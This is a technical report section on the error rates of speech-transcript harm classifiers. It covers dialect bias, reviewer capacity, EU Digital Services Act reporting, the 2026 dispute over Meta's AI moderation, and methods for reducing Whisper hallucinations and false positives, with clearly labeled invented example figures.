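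Operators shouldn't use differences in the base rate of harm to excuse every gap in false positive rate (FPR) between groups. If recall and precision are equal across groups, a doubled FPR is unavoidable for one group only if harm is about twice as common in that group. An operator making that argument would need labels from people who know the dialect, since annotators who mistake teasing for abuse inflate the measured base rate. There is also a good case for prioritizing equal FPRs when a flag leads to a penalty, because the FPR is a person's risk of being flagged for saying something harmless.

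### Matching the action to the evidence

The costs of a mistake depend on what a flag triggers, so one system may need several thresholds. The following is a suggestion, not an established standard:

| Action | What a mistake does | What the operator should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Keeps a private remark on file | Recall measured on the service's own transcripts |
| Send it to a reviewer | Lets a stranger hear a private conversation | Enough reviewers for the expected flags |
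| Block a reply or mute someone briefly | Interrupts a harmless conversation | FPR for each dialect, measured on ASR transcripts |
| Suspend an account or alert the police | Costs someone an account, or brings police to the door | A person who has heard the audio in context, and a way to appeal |

Some threats are too urgent for a long review. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. A reviewer still has time to listen to a ten-second clip first, which would show whether the caller said "kill" or "call".

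Reviewer capacity often determines the real threshold. At one minute each, the 10,890 flags in the example would take about 180 hours. Four people with seven hours each could check 1,680. If they picked flags at random, they would find about 139 of the 900 harmful utterances. If they started with the highest scores, they could check all 1,599 flags that score 0.9 or more and would find at least 600. Reviewers should also check some speech that the classifier did not flag, but only about one unflagged utterance in 9,900 is harmful. Sampling mostly from scores just below the threshold would find more harmful speech than sampling at random.

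Reviewers, like the annotators in an audit, have to work from the recording and hear both the remark and what led up to it. It also helps if they know the speaker's dialect and judge the clip before seeing the classifier's score.

Giving reviewers audio reduces privacy because somebody has to store it. At a precision of 8%, about 11 of every 12 stored clips would be harmless, and many would include other people's voices. Deleting all audio after transcription avoids this but leaves a speaker with no way to prove that the transcript is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to keep only the audio around flags, limit who can open it, and delete it once the time for appeals has passed. The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a penalty, so platforms would have to keep the audio behind a penalty for at least that long.

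The Act also requires hosting services to give reasons for a penalty and disclose any use of automation, and it bars online platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. These duties apply to services that host content, so they may not cover every live voice channel. For speech, a useful notice would include the transcript and the audio clip so that the speaker could point out transcription errors.

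Successful appeals are a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes. Willingness to appeal varies between people and groups, as Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. If a service wrongly mutes 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 appeal in the first but 10 in the second, counting successful appeals could suggest that the first group suffers four times as many errors.

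### Letting a classifier pass on hard cases

An operator can also let a classifier act only when it is confident and send the remaining cases to a better judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the cut-off using a set of items that people have already judged, usually 500 in their tests:

1. Start with a very strict confidence cut-off, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with people on the items above it.
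2. Calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
3. Lower the cut-off step by step, stopping before that highest plausible rate exceeds the tolerated rate *α*.
4. In use, accept verdicts above the cut-off and pass the others to a stronger model, which has a cut-off of its own. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

With *λ* as the cut-off, the method guarantees that

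$$\Pr(\text{model agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

except for a small chance *δ*, which the operator also chooses, that the judged items were misleading.

The team tested this on a different task from moderation, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain of models met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials. It gave a verdict on 63% of pairs and left the rest undecided. When the team set GPT-4's confidence cut-off at 0.85, as if its confidence were already calibrated, GPT-4 judged 95% of pairs but met the target in only 0.1% of trials.

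An operator using the method to detect harm should apply the guarantee to flags alone. When 99.9% of items are harmless, a model that never flags anything would meet a target for agreement across all items. For at least 95% of automatic flags to be right, with *δ* at 10%, the operator would need 45 checked flags above the cut-off with no errors, or 77 with one error. The guarantee is for agreement with the people who labeled the data, so if they misread AAE, the system will repeat their mistake.

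The method assumes that the judged items come from the same source as the items it is later used on. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting cut-offs on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. Moving from clean text to faulty transcripts, or to a dialect missing from the judged items, could be a much larger change. The guarantee is also an average, so it can fail for a small group even when it holds overall.

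The next reviewer of flagged speech should have the recording, because a stronger model that reads the same wrong transcript can do little better than the first model.

### Live calls and voice assistants

If a voice assistant stops talking when a monitor flags the user, no one has time to review the flag first. At an FPR of 1% per turn, the assistant would stop at least once in 39% of harmless conversations with 50 user turns, if errors were independent. To keep that share below 1%, the FPR per turn would have to be about 0.02%. Asking "Did you say 'call'?" is much less disruptive than ending the conversation, and it lets the user correct the transcript.

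The assistant's replies are easier to monitor than the user's speech. If the assistant generates its reply as text before speaking, the classifier can score that text directly, without ASR errors.

Anyone who relies on a classifier to oversee a voice system should also be careful about treating unflagged speech as safe. In the example, the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 harmful utterances, and a garbled transcript may hide harm from every later check that uses the same text. People who are penalized for ordinary remarks may also change how they talk or stop using voice chat, which error rates don't measure.

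### The dispute over Meta's moderation

The largest public argument about automated moderation in 2026 concerns posts and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It provides no direct evidence on speech transcripts, but it depends on the same error rates.

In March, Meta (2026) announced that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. It reported that in early tests these systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced mistakes by more than 60%. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods, and people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that language models had replaced human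 reviewers for about half of review requests by June.

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays some employees' complaints to the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that it shouldn't. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's account of appeals, unless people get involved only at the last stage.

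Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while the AI gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up nine-tenths of the content and 15% wrong in the rest. The AI's overall error rate is then 8.7%, so it makes 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall but 50% more in the smaller group of languages. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the average Meta published.

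The company's other figures differ widely depending on whether mistakes are measured as a share of all posts or of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Both figures can be correct because Meta removes less than 1% of posts.

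Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed content to estimate precision, which is much better evidence than counting appeals. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, according to Meta figures quoted by Social Media Today. These totals give no sign that removals became less accurate as automation spread, but they include human decisions and are not broken down by language.

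Precision does not measure how much harmful content a classifier misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while content that broke its rules remained about as common in most areas. Social Media Today counters that a company that removes less will make fewer mistakes, and notes a 20% drop in Meta's proactive action on bullying.

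This fall's election disputes are weaker evidence about classifiers. Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually heavy posting, then blamed its network security systems the next day.

A complaint in Brazil involved an error more like those in transcripts. President Lula's campaign objected that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling his opponent a "future prisoner" into "future president". A reviewer reading only the translation would have had no reason to doubt it. Prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation that the errors were technical. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally. Technical errors can affect some groups more than others without anyone intending it, as they do with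 dialects, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether the errors were technical. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

### What platforms must report in the EU

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Most small companies are exempt. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), companies must report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and may report audio separately. The largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language.

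Accuracy is the least informative of the three. The classifier that opened this section is right about 99.0% of the time, while one that never flags anything would be right 99.9% of the time. The regulation also requires recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense, because recall depends on harmful content that the system did not remove. It doesn't require the FPR, which readers could calculate from precision and recall only if they also knew the base rate, and this part of the template doesn't require that either.

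Davy calls the accuracy information that platforms have published under Article 15 essentially meaningless so far. The new template is stricter, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined eight large platforms' first reports using it and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight.

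The template has no place for dialect. All English goes into one row, so a platform could wrongly flag speakers of Irish English twice as often as other English speakers and still fill in every required field correctly.

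## Reducing false positives without missing more harm

Telling harmful remarks from harmless ones more accurately requires a better transcript or a better classifier. Raising the threshold or applying temperature scaling doesn't improve that accuracy. A lower false positive rate (FPR) alone doesn't show that a repair helps, because several common repairs work by deleting text, and a system that transcribes nothing has an FPR of zero.

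### Detecting silence

Whisper produces the most invented text when nobody is speaking, so the simplest fix is a voice activity detector, a small model that removes the parts of a recording without speech before transcription. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a version of Whisper that includes such a detector. It reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from an average of 47% to 5%. It also rejected none of the audiobook clips they used as a check, so the detector does not seem to discard clear speech.

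Removing audio that a speech detector labels as silence can also remove whispered words. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, ran Whisper large-v3 with Silero, a popular detector. When they used Silero only to choose where to cut the audio, the word error rate (WER) on whispered English was 10.1%. When they also used it to remove apparent silence, WER rose to 51.4%, and 45% of the words were missing. WER on speech from a quiet room barely changed, so testing only ordinary speech would not have revealed the problem. The whispered set had only 16 messages from one speaker, but in a public collection with 107 speakers the same change raised WER from 11.5% to 38.3%.

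People whisper to avoid being overheard, and may do so when threatening someone or asking for help. Making Silero less strict helped only a little. Another detector, TEN, kept WER on whispered speech at 10.7%, but Whisper still produced text for two of ten silent clips, compared with none with Silero.

An operator who buys transcription as a service may not know what it leaves out. In the same study, Zoom's service and two from AssemblyAI left out 26–28% of whispered words, while seven other systems left out at most 3%. The team works for a dictation software company that is developing its own ASR model, but the team has published its code and transcripts.

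### Suppressing invented text

Some remedies don't require changing the model. Lowering the no-speech cut-off from the default 0.6 to 0.4 reduced the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper medium invented text from 29% to 13%, but the model also rejected 0.8% of real speech at that setting. On large-v3, lowering the cut-off to 0.5 made almost no difference.

Another option is a blocklist of phrases that Whisper often invents. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's list barely helped on city sounds, where the share of clips with invented text fell from 76.1% to 75.4%. A much longer list in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) does better. It has 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, and 54% of large-v3's output on recordings without speech exactly matched one of them. But most of the phrases Whisper often invents are harmless, so removing them does little to lower the FPR. Adding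 invented threats to the list would also remove those threats from transcripts when someone actually said them.

Three teams changed what happens inside Whisper:

- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, switched off attention heads, the parts of the model that decide which earlier text to draw on. Switching off three of the 20 heads in each decoder layer removed about three-quarters of the invented text. The team then trained only those three on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. Training the whole decoder this way nearly eliminated invented text but raised WER on real speech to 100%.
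- Aparin and colleagues steered Whisper without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only 50 are active at a time. They found the features that best predicted invented text and shifted ten of them during transcription.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared Whisper's internal activity on non-speech clips that did and did not produce text. Their method removes the part of the activity that distinguishes the two. A "gated" version does this only when Whisper already suspects that a clip has no speech.

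All three teams tested large-v3 on the same collection of city sounds, and on easier and harder audiobook recordings:

| Method | City sounds with invented text | WER, easier speech | WER, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Steering one layer | 96.0% → 30.7% | 2.1% → 2.4% | 4.0% → 4.9% |
| Steering two layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% | 4.0% → 7.6% |
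| Removal, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% | 5.9% → 6.6% |
| Removal, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% | 5.9% → 13.1% |

The starting rates differ because the teams filtered and counted Whisper's output differently, so each method is best judged against its own baseline. Retraining three heads reduced transcription accuracy on real speech the least.

By steering two layers, Aparin and colleagues reduced invented text from 86.9% to 27.3% of all their non-speech clips. Word error rate nearly doubled on the harder English recordings, though they call the loss of accuracy on speech small. Steering one layer reduced invented text to 29.0% of clips with much less harm to English accuracy. On one Chinese test set, two-layer steering raised the share of wrong characters from 9% to 60%, probably because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech. Accuracy could also fall on a dialect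 missing from the training data, though the team did not test this.

Deleting real speech also limits recall. With gated removal, Whisper medium rejected 10% of the harder audiobook clips as non-speech. If it rejected harmful speech as often, the classifier could catch at most 90% of it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest keeping doubtful clips for a second transcription or human review.

Training a model to write nothing when there is no speech can have the same effect. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose training included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9% of non-speech sounds, compared with 81% for ordinary turbo, but it recovered only 41% of the phrases in the audio, compared with 68%. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, so a transcript might omit somebody shouting "stop, stop, stop". However, most of the test phrases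 were in languages that the model handled worse after the Malay training, so the training on non-speech audio may not explain much of the loss.

Zolkepli's main experiment is better evidence because it compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were also trained on synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. Adding these recordings improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs and reduced text on real voice-free audio in 31. The model that Zolkepli considers best wrote words for one of 42 silent clips, versus 26 for the original model, and recovered 83% of spoken phrases instead of 70%. However, it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without speech, and its average error rate across 58 languages rose. By the same logic, a team that retrains ASR for a safety system should include recordings of people making threats as well as silence.

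### Restoring punctuation

Punctuation restoration models predict a transcript's missing question marks and sentence breaks, using the words and sometimes the speaker's pauses and pitch. A model that uses only the words has to guess whether "you're going to hurt her" was a question.

Current systems still make many such mistakes. On quiet English speech, Mansoor and colleagues found error rates of 3.9% to 13.6% when they ignored punctuation and capitalization, and 8.8% to 22.8% when they included them. They did not report question-mark errors separately or test a safety classifier.

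Some services also offer a setting that removes repetitions and self-corrections from transcripts. This suits dictated email but is risky for a monitor. If someone says "I'll kill, I mean call, him tonight", the setting deletes "kill" and prevents a possible false positive, but it would also delete a real threat that the speaker hastily took back.

The alternative is to train the classifier on unpunctuated text. That raised accuracy by about ten points in Ortega and colleagues' earlier study of dialogue acts, and it avoids adding another model that can make mistakes.

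### Using several candidate transcripts

ASR software usually considers several transcripts and outputs the likeliest. If it also reports the others, the classifier can score each one and average the scores:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of candidate *i* and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is its harm score. Suppose "I'm going to kill him" has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.90, and two versions with "call" share the other 0.5 and each score 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, scoring only the most likely transcript would flag the remark, but the average is 0.47, so the system lets it through. That is correct if the speaker said "call" but misses a threat if the speaker said "kill". Using the highest score would catch the threat, but it would also flag many more harmless remarks about calling someone. Disagreement between the candidates' scores is useful because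 it identifies clips that a person should listen to.

This works only if the software reports low confidence when it makes mistakes. Amazon's service was often confident about the swear words it wrongly inserted into transcripts of children's videos. A second ASR system gives a more independent check. Zolkepli collected clips on which Whisper large-v3 got stuck repeating itself, and turbo did so on only 17% of them. But Mansoor's team found that all eleven systems made some of the same errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic, so agreement between systems may be weaker evidence of a correct transcript for dialect speakers.

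### Training the classifier on noisy transcripts

A classifier trained only on clean text may perform poorly on transcripts with ASR errors. Noise augmentation adds these errors to the training data. The developer can produce them by back-transcription, the method described earlier for audits, and train the classifier on the resulting transcripts with the original labels.

*AudioGuard* reports that this raised its text classifier's accuracy from 0.902 to 0.936 on the speech part of its benchmark, and from 0.932 to 0.959 on a set made with a commercial voice generator. On the first set, the classifier made about a third fewer errors.

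However, accuracy can improve while the FPR gets worse. Half of the benchmark's English content is harmful and half is harmless, so a classifier with a recall of 90.2% and an FPR of 9.8% would have an accuracy of 0.902. If its recall rose to 98.2% and its FPR to 11.0%, its accuracy would rise to 0.936. The published gain could therefore have come with more false positives. The benchmark also includes only examples on which three annotators agreed, which leaves out the ambiguous remarks that are hardest to classify.

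*AudioGuard* also reports that the whole system's accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.793 when noise was added. The test's label includes the word "overlapping", but the researchers mixed in ten recordings of background noise and do not mention a second speaker. An answer counted as correct only if the system also identified the type of voice, such as a child's or a celebrity's, so the drop does not measure the noise's effect on the text classifier alone.

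Training a classifier on transcripts that keep their original labels can cause false positives. If the ASR software turns "I'll kill you" into "I'll call you" and the label remains "harmful", the classifier learns to flag harmless mentions of phone calls. Developers should drop examples in which transcription has removed the harm. Harmless sentences in which the software has inserted a swear word are useful for training, but too many of them could teach the classifier to ignore real abuse.

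Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for dialect speakers in training data, as they are in audits, because ASR won't make the same mistakes on a standard-sounding voice that it makes on African American English (AAE). Recordings of AAE speakers, transcribed by several ASR systems, would be better.

### Keeping verdicts stable across paraphrases

A guard model's verdict can change when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which a Llama Guard-style model scored two polite refusals for safety. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 0.98 out of 1 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

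To reduce these swings, the researchers had a language model write paraphrases of each text and discard those that changed the meaning. They then trained the guard model to give every version the same score, without using human labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The model's score for version *i* is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *p̂* is the shared target. When the researchers used the average score as the target, the model drifted toward classifying everything as safe, which made it consistent but less accurate. They got better results by setting the target near the majority of the scores. If most versions looked unsafe, the target stayed low even if a few looked very safe.

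With this method, paraphrases changed Llama Guard 3's verdict 25% of the time, down from 45%, averaged over three levels of confidence. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Five of the six models became more accurate, and the sixth's accuracy changed very little.

The results on unfamiliar styles are more worrying for dialect. The researchers rewrote texts in styles not used in training: legal prose, melodrama, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. Among texts that the models had classified as safe with high confidence, verdict changes became more common in three of the six models. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of texts with at least one "unsafe" verdict, a potential false positive caused by style alone, rose from 19% to 27%.

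An operator could adapt the method by using the matched dialect pairs described earlier as paraphrases. Human labels would still be necessary, because a model that flags both versions of a harmless remark is consistent but wrong. The operator should never treat a faulty transcript as a paraphrase of the original, because that would teach the model to score "kill" and "call" alike.

### Reducing dialect bias

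If annotators misread a dialect, the most direct fix is to have people who speak it relabel the training data. Some labels will become more severe, because the aim is accuracy. In the tweets that Dorn and colleagues studied, AAE speakers marked most emotions more often than the other annotators did, but the others marked disgust more often in tweets with many AAE features. AAE speakers also agreed with one another more about anger, with a kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.50 for the others. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But one person labeled about a quarter of the AAE tweets, so a training set would need more annotators.

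General training on community writing seems to help less. Dorn's team tested Latimer, a model built on GPT and fine-tuned on oral histories, folk tales and grassroots publications. It wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in tweets with many AAE features as in other tweets, little better than GPT-4o mini's ratio of 2.8. For disgust, Latimer's ratio was 2.3 and GPT-4o mini's was 2.9. Latimer was also slightly less accurate overall. These results are for emotion detection in tweets, and fine-tuning on AAE examples labeled for harm might help more.

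Automatic debiasing is meant to reduce bias without the cost of new labels. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* trains a second model to predict the dialect from the classifier's internal representation, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. It reports a much lower FPR on AAE with little loss of accuracy on written posts. But in 2021 Xuhui Zhou and colleagues tested several other automatic methods on toxicity detectors and found they did little to prevent dialect bias. Correcting the labels worked better, even when the corrections came from machine translations of AAE into standard English.

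Bias reduction that works on written text can fail on speech transcripts. In the study by Resende and colleagues, the reduced-bias version of Detoxify seemed to work on tweets but not on interview transcripts.

### Adding the audio

A laugh or a friendly tone in the audio could prevent false positives that a transcript alone cannot, although Bell and colleagues' results on this were mixed. *AudioGuard* shows little sign of an advantage from using audio. Gemini 3, which received the audio directly, judged the content correctly in 93.4% of the speech clips, and the benchmark's own text classifier was correct in 93.6% using transcripts. However, most of the speech was synthetic and may have carried little natural emotion.

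Audio can also bring back a bias that standard spelling removes, because an audio classifier receives the speaker's pronunciation and could learn to associate an accent with harm. Tone labels could introduce bias too. Dorn's team cites research showing that white people often misread African Americans' positive emotions as negative, and a model trained on white annotators' labels could learn the same mistake.

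An operator might flag a remark only when a transcript classifier and a voice classifier both rate it as threatening. The false positive rate would be no higher than that of either classifier alone, but recall would be no higher either, and the system would miss a threat spoken calmly.

### An acceptance check

Before adopting any of these repairs, an operator can require it to pass a test for every group *g*, meaning one dialect with one kind of transcript:

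$$\text{FPR}_g^{\text{after}} < \text{FPR}_g^{\text{before}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{recall}_g^{\text{after}} \ge \text{recall}_g^{\text{before}} - \delta$$

This suggested method is not an established standard. The operator chooses *δ*, the largest acceptable loss of recall, before seeing the results. The transcripts should cover clean, noisy and whispered speech. Reference transcripts are also worth testing when the repair changes the classifier. Any harmful clip that the system drops before classification counts as missed.

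The speakers must be new, and so must at least one ASR system. Otherwise the repair may have learned the habits of particular voices or the mistakes of one piece of software. In this invented example, none of the speakers took part in the repair. Each row has different speakers, with 4,000 harmless and 400 harmful clips for standard English and 1,000 and 100 for AAE:

| Speakers | ASR system | FPR before | FPR after | Recall before | Recall after |
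|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | Used in the repair | 2.0% | 1.0% | 75% | 77% |
| Standard English | New | 2.2% | 1.4% | 73% | 75% |
| AAE | Used in the repair | 4.0% | 3.6% | 72% | 72% |
| AAE | New | 4.3% | 5.2% | 70% | 61% |
| All clips | Both | 2.5% | 1.8% | 73.4% | 74.1% |

Overall, the repair removes more than a quarter of the false positives and catches slightly more harm. But it fails for AAE speakers with the new ASR system, where it produces more false positives and misses nine more threats in every hundred. Testing only the familiar ASR system would not have revealed this failure.

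The AAE rows have too few clips to be conclusive. A fall from 4.0% to 3.6% is a difference of four clips, which could easily be chance. If a repair changes the verdict on a tenth of harmful clips, measuring the change in recall to within two percentage points takes about 960 harmful clips per row. Few operators will have that many real threats from speakers of one dialect, but they can ask those speakers to record scripted threats and can report the results for those recordings separately.

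The repair should also achieve a lower FPR than the old system would with a higher threshold. To check this, the operator can raise the old system's threshold until its recall matches that of the repaired system, then compare the two FPRs in each row. If the old system does as well, the repair has only made the classifier flag fewer transcripts. Vendors can change hosted ASR services without any action by the customer, so the operator needs to repeat the check when a new version is released.
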